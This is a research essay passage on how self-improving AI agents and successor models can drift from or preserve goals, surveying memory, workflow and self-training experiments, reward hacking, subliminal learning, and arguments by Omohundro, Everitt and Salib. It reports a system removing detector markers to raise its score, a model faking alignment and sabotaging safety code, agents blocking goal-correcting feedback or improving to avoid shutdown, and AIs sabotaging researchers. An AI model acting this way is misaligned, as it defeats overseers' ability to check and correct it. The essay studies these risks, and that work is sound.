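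Shao and colleagues' second memory experiment tested something closer to a learned proxy goal. They wrote 40 cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history that made some shortcut look successful. In one medical case, a user had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and advice to breathe deeply. None of the seven models did anything unsafe without the histories. In more than 60% of cases with them, leading models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took actions that had worked before but harmed users or other stakeholders. The researchers designed the histories to mislead, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often such behaviour happens in ordinary use.

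The experiment also doesn't show whether the feedback replaced the models' goals. A model whose goal had always been good ratings would have behaved well without a history, because it had no evidence that a shortcut would earn higher ratings. The researchers could have tested this by adding a few recent cases in which the shortcut got bad ratings and checking whether the models stopped using it.

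Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. In a simulated customer service job lasting 100 rounds, an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B was stable until its behaviour collapsed at round 60. In the preceding ten rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. The researchers tested the agent with only ten questions every ten rounds, but the cause is fairly clear from its logs.

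Telling agents to treat their memories as references rather than rules lowered the average unsafe rate in the 40 cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. It also raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, which reversed just over a quarter of its earlier drop.

Learning from experience may also make an agent easier to hijack. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026) tested whether agents follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in material they read. Against an agent based on GPT-OSS-20B, these attacks succeeded in 31.6%, 2.7% and 0% of the episodes where it read the material, across three tasks. Against a version that had learned from its own experience, the rates were 72.5%, 7.5% and 35%. The increase from 2.7% to 7.5% is weak evidence, since 7.5% may represent only three episodes out of 40.

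### Tools and workflows

An agent that writes and reuses its own tools can carry a mistake into later work. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task might be to write a tool that unpacks an archive into a folder, and the second might involve an archive rigged to write files outside that folder. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time, and faulty tools from the first task caused about half of these failures. The paper's introduction gives a figure of over 76%, but only the worst model, GPT-4o, had a rate that high. The study doesn't show whether the agents would have done better by writing new code each time.

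The agents were also bad at spotting malicious code in other people's software. The researchers hid such code in popular GitHub projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The most careful model refused 7.28% of the time, but this rose to 69% when its instructions included checking for safety first. Since a simple reminder helped so much, the original failure was probably carelessness rather than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

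A workflow is the sequence of steps a system uses to complete a task. A program called AFlow spent 20 rounds searching for the best workflow for coding problems, with Qwen2.5-72B carrying out the steps. In the workflow it selected, the model writes three answers and a final step picks the best. Refusals of requests for malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of those requests that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, even though the workflow looks harmless.

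The model's own inclinations need not have changed. If it refuses 36.3% of the time, three independent attempts will all end in refusal only 4.8% of the time. This is close to the observed 5.6%, as we would expect if the final step picked a refusal only when it had no other option. Real attempts at the same request aren't independent, though, so the match may be partly luck. Shao and colleagues found that the final step favoured detailed answers. For instance, it picked a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only simulated this by printing text.

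This is a clear example of selection amplifying a fixed proxy. Detail usually indicates quality in ordinary coding tasks, but it makes the answer to a request for malicious code more dangerous. Adding a safety instruction to the final step raised refusals only to 13.1%, and 77.5% of the requests still succeeded.

### Training on tasks the model sets itself

The strongest loop that Shao and colleagues tested changes the model's weights. In a method called Absolute-Zero, a model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them. They tested several Qwen2.5 models trained this way and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on planning tasks generated by a similar method. All of them became gradually less safe over 200 training steps, whereas the customer service agent collapsed suddenly.

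Another agent, which operates computers, trained on increasingly difficult tasks based on its own failures. Before this training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

This decline happened even when the self-made training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A likely explanation is that rewards for solving coding problems do nothing to maintain refusals, so refusals can weaken as the weights change. If so, the training weakened a restraint rather than amplifying a proxy goal. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level.

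Self-training can also improve safety if the loop selects for it. Pu and colleagues' method, ReSI, compares candidate updates and keeps the one with the largest gain in safety, provided the updated model still follows instructions and helps with harmless requests. Each of the four models in the study went through one to three such updates. This is a form of correction, but it depends on how well the safety test reflects what people want.

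### Systems that change their own code and tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, creates modified versions of a coding agent, tests them and builds on the promising ones. Some of its agents claimed to have run tests that they had not run. The researchers asked the system to fix this and scored its attempts with a detector that relied on markers in the agents' logs. One version removed the markers, against its instructions, which improved its score without solving the underlying problem.

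Here the system pursued a fixed proxy, the detector's score, more strongly. The search found a way to raise the score without making the agent more honest. The fault was in the reward that people had written, so this result doesn't show that the model had learned a wrong goal of its own.

Bad habits can also outlast the feedback that caused them. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both another agent and its own method of improvement. Some of its test tasks used certificates that normal web security checks reject, so the system added a standing instruction to skip those checks. Later versions inherited this instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after more rounds of improvement on clean tasks. The system looks more like the agent with a refunding habit than the one that pursues high ratings.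 However, the clean tasks may not have penalised skipping the checks, in which case the new feedback did nothing to discourage the habit.

A system that also revises its own tests may no longer be able to tell whether it is improving. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a system that develops its skills and its metric together. The metric combines small detectors that look for flaws. The system adjusts the metric to agree with ten reference examples, then checks it against another reference that it never uses for adjustment. Pu and colleagues report that without these fixed references, a metric for written reports passed almost everything. Such a metric doesn't select for the true goal or for any particular proxy, because it counts nearly every change as a success.

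Ten examples are enough to catch a metric that passes everything, as long as some of the examples are bad. They are less likely to catch smaller faults, since a metric that is wrong in 10% of cases has a 35% chance of judging all ten correctly.

Keeping the same metric forever isn't ideal either, because a system can outgrow its tests or learn to exploit them. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) point out that the search methods behind self-improving agents generally assume a fixed criterion. Their system improves agents and evaluators together. A University of Cambridge post about this work, *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), argues that evaluation should improve automatically to keep up with the system being evaluated.

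There is some evidence that a system can improve its own evaluation criteria. In *SkillCoach* (2026), a system revised its rubrics for judging how agents use their skills, and the rubrics' coverage of points that human annotators considered important rose from 71.6% to 83.7%. The researchers could tell that this was an improvement because they compared the rubrics with a human standard that the system could not revise.

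### Does one hack lead to other misconduct?

If a loop rewards an exploit, the agent might learn only that exploit, or it might become more willing to misbehave in general. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic investigated this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where those methods worked.

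As the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' goals, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code for safety research. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat-like tests, but some of the misbehaviour continued when it worked as an agent.

The wider misconduct depended on how the researchers presented cheating. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated but showed much less of the other misconduct. Training rewarded the same exploits in both cases, so the model seems to have learned a general lesson from breaking rules, not just that cheating works.

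Most of the new misconduct didn't raise the model's test scores, so it looks more like a partial replacement of the model's goals or character than like pursuing the proxy harder. But this training took place before release, and the researchers had told the model about the cheats in advance. A deployed agent that trains its own weights on exploits it has discovered would be in a fairly similar position. The experiment is much weaker evidence about agents that store a successful trick only in memory.

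### Can a limit on drift prevent this?

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that monitors self-improvement and stops it when a system drifts too far. The researchers tested it with Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks, divided equally between coding, maths and factual questions that invite common misconceptions. The model critiqued and revised its work for up to 20 cycles per task. A *Goal Drift Index* combined four kinds of change in the model's output: meaning (weighted 0.38), statistical distribution (0.29), structure (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12). The researchers set the weights using human-labelled examples of drift, and used a threshold of 0.44.

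Quality rose by 18.3% in coding, 16.8% in maths and 3.8% on the factual questions, while the average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that a system can improve itself in this way while preserving its alignment.

Despite its name, the index measures how much the model's output changes, and like KL divergence it doesn't measure the direction of the change. It may therefore be high for a model that fixes a broken program and close to zero for one that gets better at serving the same wrong goal. If the index is a weighted sum of four components that each run from 0 to 1, even an answer that changes entirely in meaning but in no other way scores only 0.38, which is below the threshold.

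The factual questions illustrate this weakness. Their average index was only 0.354, but Sahoo and colleagues recorded 170 rule violations on them, including 91 fabrications. Separate checks for specific faults found these violations. Those checks are probably the more useful part of the framework, but they work only for faults that someone has listed.

Some of the paper's figures also conflict. It reports that 173 of the 189 tasks (91.5%) converged, but elsewhere gives the convergence rate as 27.5%. It also reports 3,780 cycles, exactly 20 per task, although it says that tasks end when they converge, which took about eight cycles on average.

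A more direct way to detect a change of goal would be to test the system after every cycle on cases where the proxy and the true goal call for different actions, without letting it learn from those cases. For a CoinRun agent that kept learning after release, testers would regularly move the coin and check whether the agent still ran past it.

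## Would a self-modifying agent keep its goal unchanged?

An agent that learns from its own results can change its goal without choosing to. A more capable agent might predict how a change to its code or weights would affect its goal, then decide whether to make the change. If it keeps a wrong goal through every improvement, each new version can pursue that goal more effectively. But the original proxy may have little effect if the goal changes along the way.

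### Judging a new goal by the old one

The best-known argument that an agent would keep its goal comes from Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008). An agent chooses actions by how well they serve its goal, and changing the goal is another action. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books, to which an arsonist suggests burning them instead. If the agent adopted this goal, it would later be pleased with every fire. But when it decides, it still loves books, so it refuses because it predicts that the change would leave fewer of them.

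By the same reasoning, the agent has a motive to change other parts of itself, since a faster algorithm would help it from then on. Omohundro expects agents to study themselves closely before making such changes and to write out their goals explicitly, so that later versions pursue the same goals. Writing out a learned goal could change it. For example, the CoinRun agent's policy and critic had learned different proxies, so an agent built from both would have to pick one when it wrote down its goal.

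Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent's goal might refer to the goal stored inside it, so that changing the stored goal is the best way to achieve it. The goal might take up so much storage that the agent deletes parts it never expects to use. Or the agent might adopt a desire for revenge, even when taking revenge would harm it, and show this desire to others so that they leave it alone. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds bargains made under pressure. A chess robot would normally resist learning to value checkers, because it would then play less chess. But if the alternative is being shut down, spending half its time on checkers lets it keep playing chess the other half. In each of these cases the change serves the old goal, so Omohundro's argument still holds even though the goal changes.

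### Three ways to evaluate the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent evaluates its future. At each step, their agents choose an ordinary action and may also choose a new utility function. In one example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that assigns the maximum value whatever happens.

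Suppose the agent has ten games left, values each win at 1 and expects to win six. After the change it would have no reason to pick good moves, so assume it would lose every game. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment with whatever utility function it will have at that moment.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function, but predicts its future actions as if it would go on choosing them in the same way.
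- A *realistic* agent uses its present utility function and predicts that a changed version of itself would act differently.

| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing its goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Might do either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent expects ten full marks. Everitt and colleagues prove that for such an agent, switching to a function that is always satisfied is an optimal choice in any situation. Afterwards it might act only to survive and keep receiving its marks, or it might not resist being switched off. Either way, it no longer has the goal of winning at chess. The ignorant agent rates the options equally, so it could wreck itself by accident.

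Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse. If it starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will do equally well by its original utility function. Bill Hibbard's earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), assumed that an agent modifies itself only when it expects a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues don't need this assumption, so their result also covers an agent that modifies itself without expecting a gain.

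### A wrong goal survives just as well

The proof works for any goal, good or bad. Suppose a version of the CoinRun agent plans ahead and values reaching the right-hand end of the level, which it expects to do in 95 levels out of 100. Its developers offer an update that would make it value the coin instead. It would then stop at the coin and reach the end in only 10 levels. The update would lower the agent's score on its present goal from 95 to 10, so the agent has the same reason to refuse as the chess agent. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that safety against self-modification is little consolation if the original goal is bad.

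A realistic agent may also try to stop feedback from improving its goal. Suppose an assistant values quick replies, and its developers have arranged for users' complaints to rewrite its utility function until it values accurate replies. Slower, more accurate replies are worse by its current goal, so it has a reason to block the complaints. An assistant that wants whatever its users want doesn't have this reason, because complaints change only its beliefs about what they want.

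Keeping a goal doesn't prevent reward hacking either. Omohundro describes a chess robot with an internal counter of games won. If its goal is to make the counter as high as possible, it can increase the number without playing. Such a robot would protect its goal as carefully as one whose goal was to win real games. Everitt and colleagues also note that their theorem doesn't rule out the chess agent altering the chess program to report wins.

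### How small mistakes can grow

Everitt and colleagues' result assumes an agent that always makes the best choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop that assumption. Their agent earns between 0 and 1 unit of utility at each step, and each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is a number below 1. The most it can earn in total is therefore 1/(1 − γ). At the start, its choice may fall short of the best one by at most ε. If it can modify itself, then

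expected loss from step t onwards ≤ min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)).

The bound grows because the agent gives little weight to distant losses. With γ = 0.9, the most it can earn is 10, and with ε = 0.1 its first choice is within 1% of perfect. But a loss that starts 44 steps later is discounted to about 1% of its size. The agent could therefore modify itself to work perfectly for 44 steps and be useless from then on, and the mistake would still count as less than 0.1. Tětek and colleagues prove that losses very close to the bound can occur.

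An agent that can't modify itself and stays within 0.1 of the best choice in every situation would have to choose well again at step 45. If an agent can modify itself, a mistake at the start can determine what kind of agent makes the later choices.

Errors in the goal, by contrast, don't grow. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 per step, it loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 out of 10, however often it rewrites itself. It accepts only changes that look good by its slightly wrong goal, so the goal never gets worse. Small errors in its beliefs about the world don't grow over time either.

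This counts against the idea that self-modification by itself makes a wrong goal worse, but the theorem requires the goal to be nearly right in every possible situation. A learned proxy may be nearly right only in familiar situations. The recommendation system that gave slight credit to fake engagement would not meet this requirement once it could easily produce bots.

The growing loss is also a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim most agents would do so badly. They assume the agent can change itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects it. The loss matters only to people who care about the distant future more than the agent does, since by its own discounted standard it never loses more than ε. Knowing that it makes mistakes might not help the agent, because it could make the same kind of mistake when reasoning about them.

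### Why an agent can't just prove its successor safe

A careful agent could require a proof before each change to itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposed Gödel machine, for example, rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. Such a proof is harder when the new version will be smarter than the old one, because the old version can't work out everything the new one will do.

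People sometimes trust systems they can't predict. The LessWrong page *Vingean reflection* points out that Deep Blue's programmers didn't know which moves the chess computer would play against Garry Kasparov. But they understood how it searched for moves, which was enough to conclude that it was trying to win. Vingean reflection means reasoning about a system in this general way, without predicting its exact outputs. Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* discusses how an agent could reason reliably about far more intelligent future versions of itself.

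Another LessWrong page, *Tiling Agents*, describes an agent that builds a similar or slightly better agent, which builds another, and so on like a row of tiles. If these agents reason by strict logic, the first can trust the rest only by proving that their conclusions will be true. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such agents in 2013 and ran into a difficulty called the *Löbian obstacle*.

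Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that uses the same axioms but is better at finding proofs. It might reason like this: "My successor will act only if it has a proof that the action is safe. Anything with a proof is true. So everything my successor does will be safe." But the agent can't prove the second sentence from its own axioms.

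The reason is a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. For any statement X, if the axioms prove "if X has a proof, then X is true", they also prove X itself. The argument uses a sentence that refers to its own proof, which logicians know how to construct. Let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then X is true."

1. Suppose L has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the axioms also prove that L has a proof. Combining this with L gives a proof of X.
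2. Step 1 uses only reasoning that is available within the axioms, so they prove "if L has a proof, then X has a proof."
3. We assumed that the axioms prove "if X has a proof, then X is true." Together with step 2, this gives "if L has a proof, then X is true." That sentence is L, so we now have a proof of L.
4. By step 1, a proof of L gives a proof of X.

The argument works for any statement X, including "1 = 2" and "releasing this virus is safe." An agent that could prove that all its proofs are reliable could therefore prove anything, and its proofs would be useless. If its axioms are consistent, the agent can prove "if this has a proof, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. It could approve each of its successor's actions by first proving that action safe, but then it would gain little from having a smarter successor. It could also build a successor with weaker axioms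 and prove those reliable, but then the axioms would get weaker with each generation.

The obstacle rules out a certain kind of proof, but an agent might accept less. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. He didn't show that such agents would keep their properties from one version to the next, but Demski and colleagues sketch results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

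An agent might be 99.9% confident that a change will preserve its goal. That would be enough for one change, but if it makes 1,000 changes with independent risks of this size, its goal has only a 37% chance of surviving them all.

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin suggests requiring a proof for each self-modification. For example, a new sorting routine might come with a proof that it always sorts correctly. This avoids the obstacle as long as a fixed program checks each proof and nobody has to trust the new version's reasoning in general. However, a learned goal is spread across a network's weights, and nobody knows how to state "still has the same goal" as a claim that can be proved. A system may also change how it makes later improvements, and Pu and colleagues warn that earlier checks may then no longer apply.

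### Salib's case against self-improvement

If an AI system can't be sure that an improved version of itself would share its goal, it might prefer not to create one. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Salib (2024) argues that most systems capable of improving themselves would have good reasons not to. People worry that they will build a powerful AI with the wrong goals, and an AI would have the same worry about its successor.

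Unlike people, an AI could train its successor on the same reward function that trained it, but Salib argues that this may not pass on its goal, because goals can misgeneralise. He imagines an AI that was rewarded for making paper clips and learned to value bending metal into the right shape. It trains a better system on the same reward, but the new system discovers that casting clips in moulds is more efficient and learns to value casting. The new system does better by the reward function, but the first AI cares about bending and has created a powerful competitor. The first AI can't copy its goal into the successor because it doesn't know how to find that goal among its own weights.

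A learned proxy goal would therefore give an AI a reason to be cautious about modifying itself that it wouldn't have if its goal were written in its code. This caution would slow amplification, since a system that refuses to improve itself can't pursue its proxy more capably.

According to Salib, what an AI does depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning an improved version with its own goals.

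| Order of abilities | What Salib expects |
|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves at first, then stops until it can align |
| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves without stopping |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both |
| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can |
| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves as soon as it can |

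Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely because it runs from the easiest ability to the hardest. Nearly everyone can understand the risk (he cites the film *Terminator 2* as a popular explanation), few people can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. When he wrote, GPT-4 could explain the risk but wasn't very good at AI research. He predicted that progress would level off when AI reached roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way." If aligning a successor turned out to be easier than he thinks, AI systems would have less reason to delay improving themselves, but people would also find it easier to align AI.

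### When is the risk worth taking?

Salib shows that self-improvement is risky for an AI, but an agent may still accept the risk if it has enough to gain. Suppose an agent would get 10 units of its proxy by staying as it is. An improved version would get 100 units if it kept the goal, which has probability p, and none if it didn't. Improving yields 100p units on average, so the agent should improve itself if p is above 0.1. Even if the agent thinks it has an 80% chance of losing its goal, improving yields an average of 20 units, twice what it would get by staying the same.

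In general, p must exceed the value of staying the same divided by the value of a successful improvement. If the improvement would yield only 12 units, p must be above 0.83. An agent that only wants full marks on a test, and already has a 99% chance of getting them, should improve itself only if p is above 0.99. Agents with modest goals therefore have good reason to follow Salib's advice. Agents that always want more of something have much less reason to follow it, and they are also the ones whose wrong goals would do the most damage.

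The threshold falls if the agent is in danger and improving itself would remove that danger. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a more advanced rival will take everything from the agent unless it improves. Staying as it is would then be worth only 5, and the agent should improve itself if p is above 0.05. With a 90% chance of being shut down unless it improves, staying as it is would be worth 1 and the threshold would fall to 0.01. If the improved version would be in just as much danger, both options lose value in the same proportion and the threshold stays at 0.1.

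The agent may also be able to wait, as Salib expects it to. If solving alignment first would raise p from 0.2 to 0.9, waiting is worth 90 and improving at once is worth 20, so the agent should wait. But if there is an 80% chance that its developers will replace it before it finishes, waiting is worth only 18, so it should improve at once. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon therefore has much less reason to wait.

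Salib thinks AI systems could avoid racing one another. They might show each other their code to prove they will keep a promise, and at first only one or a few of them may be able to improve themselves. They might also try to stop people from building better AI, for example by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their programs. Salib presents this partly as a way AI could save people from themselves, but it would also mean that systems with wrong goals were sabotaging their developers' work.

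### Replies to Salib

Some improvements pose little risk to the goal. An AI could move to faster hardware, learn more facts, use better tools or make temporary copies that it deletes after each task. If a step like this would triple its output from 10 units to 30, with a 99% chance of keeping its goal, the expected value is 29.7 units, compared with 10 for making no change. Several such steps might also make the AI better at aligning a more ambitious successor.

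Salib agrees that faster hardware is relatively low-risk, but doubts that it is entirely safe. A human mind running at enormous speed would find the slow outside world very hard to deal with, and its priorities might change. Copies of an AI could become rivals if its goal refers to the AI itself. With the goal "as much metal as possible bent by me", for example, each copy wants the metal for itself. He expects such goals to be common because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. An AI could still improve itself by gaining tools and knowledge, which create no rivals.

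An AI also might not care what its successor wants. Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic and ignorant agents have no reason to protect their present goals, and a system that acts only from habit doesn't consider its future. Even an agent that plans may want only to finish its current task or to follow a rule such as never lying, and a successor with other goals needn't interfere with either. Today's models may be closer to these cases than to Salib's AI. What models say they would choose for their successors is weak evidence of what they would do, because stated preferences made no detectable difference to models' effort in Zhou and Ackerman's tests.

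The AI may not get to decide whether its goal changes. Salib accepts that people could make AI superhuman without the help of self-improving systems. When developers train a model further, they change its weights without its agreement, and the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code because researchers built it to. A model that wanted to keep its goal would have to resist, but one that simply does the work it is given might help build a successor without considering whether its goal would survive.

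## What does a model pass on when it builds its successor?

Developers already use existing models to write training examples, grade answers, run tests and suggest experiments for new models. If an older model has learned a proxy goal, any of this work could pass that goal on to the new model. The older model might do this deliberately, or it might have no aim for its successor and pass the goal on because nobody noticed it.

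### Four routes into a successor

A model can pass on its learned proxy goal most directly through training data. If a new agent learns to play CoinRun by imitating an older one that has learned to go right instead of seeking the coin, the new agent will learn to go right as well. Moving the coin around and keeping only the levels where the older agent reached it wouldn't help much, because the agent still went right in those levels and met the coin on the way. The new agent needs examples of turning back for a missed coin, which the older one can't supply.

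When an older model grades a new model's answers, the older model's standards determine the new model's reward. If the grader slightly overrates confident answers, the new model gets more reward for sounding confident. But the new model may learn a different goal that gets the same reward, like the successor of Salib's paper-clip AI.

An older model might also test several versions of the new model, called checkpoints, and pick one to release. Suppose 5% of checkpoints have some fault and the older model picks one of 16. If its tests don't detect the fault, the chance that the chosen checkpoint has it stays at 5%. If faulty checkpoints always score higher than the others, the chance rises to 56%. But if none of the checkpoints has the fault, choosing among them can't introduce it.

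Research choices affect the successor's goal less directly. A decision about which experiment to run seems unlikely to pass on a goal as specific as "go right". But a model that treats a high test score as success will tend to recommend methods that raise the score, and any faults the test misses will remain.

| Route | How a proxy could pass without intent | How a model could pass it on purpose | When nothing passes |
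|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The successor copies behaviour that fits the proxy | It slants the examples | The examples show correct behaviour where proxy and true goal differ |
| Grades and rewards | The grader's bias becomes part of the reward | It favours answers that serve its goal | An outside rule decides, as in the game of Go |
| Tests and checkpoints | Biased tests favour flawed candidates | It picks the candidate closest to itself | No candidate has the proxy |
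| Research choices | Effort goes into whatever raises the score | It abandons or hides a useful fix | The choice affects only speed or cost |

### How much of this work do models do now?

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* reported that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude wrote much of it, while the engineer directed and reviewed. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The increase still matters for what a model passes on to its successor, because an engineer who spends as long as before checking eight times as much code can give each line only an eighth of the attention.

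The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If both estimates are right, the pace would have risen by about 20% without AI, instead of doubling.

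These estimates depend heavily on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could speed up other developers.

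Anthropic's own earlier estimates were a little lower. Its report on Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and its report on Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. But in staff polls, employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little thought and faster individuals don't necessarily make a faster company.

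For now, models mostly assist human researchers. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". METR did see signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028 an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment.

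Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly come from AI. In a filing for its planned share sale, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed an early warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in this review and saw only the public version.

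None of these figures measures how much a model passes on to its successor. A model could write nearly all of its successor's code without passing on a goal, if the code did only what the engineers specified. It could also pass on a great deal by writing a small share of the training examples.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Checking a model's training examples for signs of a proxy may not be enough. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to it. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a correctly formatted list of numbers, then trained a "student" model on what remained, without the instruction about owls.

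When the experimenters asked the student, a small OpenAI model called GPT-4.1 nano, for its favourite animal, it chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. In another version, the teacher was a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and the filter also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Students trained on the remaining data gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions nearly 10% of the time. The original model never did, and students of a normal teacher did so less than 1% of the time.

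The effect appeared only when teacher and student shared a base model, meaning that they started from the same or nearly the same weights. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher did not have this effect on a Qwen student. A model with two weights, a and b, can illustrate why. Suppose a alone determines the model's preference for owls, while the numbers it outputs depend on a + b. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises a by 1, and so raises a + b by 1. The student starts with the weights the teacher had before this training, and trains only to match the teacher's numbers. Gradient descent adjusts both weights equally, so it raises each by 0.5. The student's preference for owls has risen half as much as the teacher's, although no example mentioned an owl. In a different network, the numbers might depend on weights that don't affect the preference for owls, and the same training would leave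 that preference unchanged.

Cloud and colleagues prove a general version. Let Δ be a small change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix that records how each output responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then change by JΔ. If the student starts from the same weights and takes a small step to imitate those outputs, its weights change in proportion to JᵀJΔ. To compare the directions of the two changes, multiply them together:

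(JᵀJΔ) · Δ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

The result is never negative, so imitation never moves the student away from the teacher's change, and moves it towards that change whenever the imitated outputs reflect any of it. This holds whatever inputs the developers use. However, this finding covers only small steps, and real training takes many.

The result is relevant when developers make a new version by training an older model further, or train two versions from one base. It gives much less reason for concern about a successor that starts from fresh random weights. The trait also seems to weaken as it passes from teacher to student. If the teacher chose owls every time, the student kept about 55% of the teacher's increase over the original 12%. After five generations at that rate, the preference would be only about 4 percentage points above the original.

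### How robust is subliminal learning?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They found the effect for more animals than Cloud and colleagues had, but also found that it depended on the training method. LoRA is a way to train a model further with fewer computing resources, by freezing its weights and adding a small adjustment to them. The adjustment's *rank* limits how complicated it can be. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has about 17 million numbers, training a rank-8 adjustment involves only 65,536 numbers.

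The effect was strongest at middle ranks. Before training, a small Qwen model chose the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so 20.8% of the time at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. When the researchers trained all the weights directly, the effect disappeared. They found no effect at any rank for the dolphin, and none in Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta.

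The student's preference for the wolf also depended on whether the opening instruction matched the one used in training. Each training example began with Qwen's standard instruction, which tells the model its name and maker. When Nief and colleagues replaced this with an instruction saying that the model was ChatGPT, the wolf's share at rank 32 fell from 50.4% to 19.9%. A student trained with the ChatGPT instruction chose the wolf 97.9% of the time with that instruction and 0.9% of the time with Qwen's.

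Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile result of LoRA settings and context. That seems right for the open models they tested, but may not cover every case. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Cloud and colleagues' GPT results depended on LoRA. Cloud and colleagues also trained all the weights of a small image classifier to imitate a teacher's outputs on images of pure noise. Those outputs had nothing to do with digits, yet the classifier learned to recognise more than half of a set of handwritten digits. The need for a matching context also gives little protection if a developer uses the same opening instruction in training and in the product.

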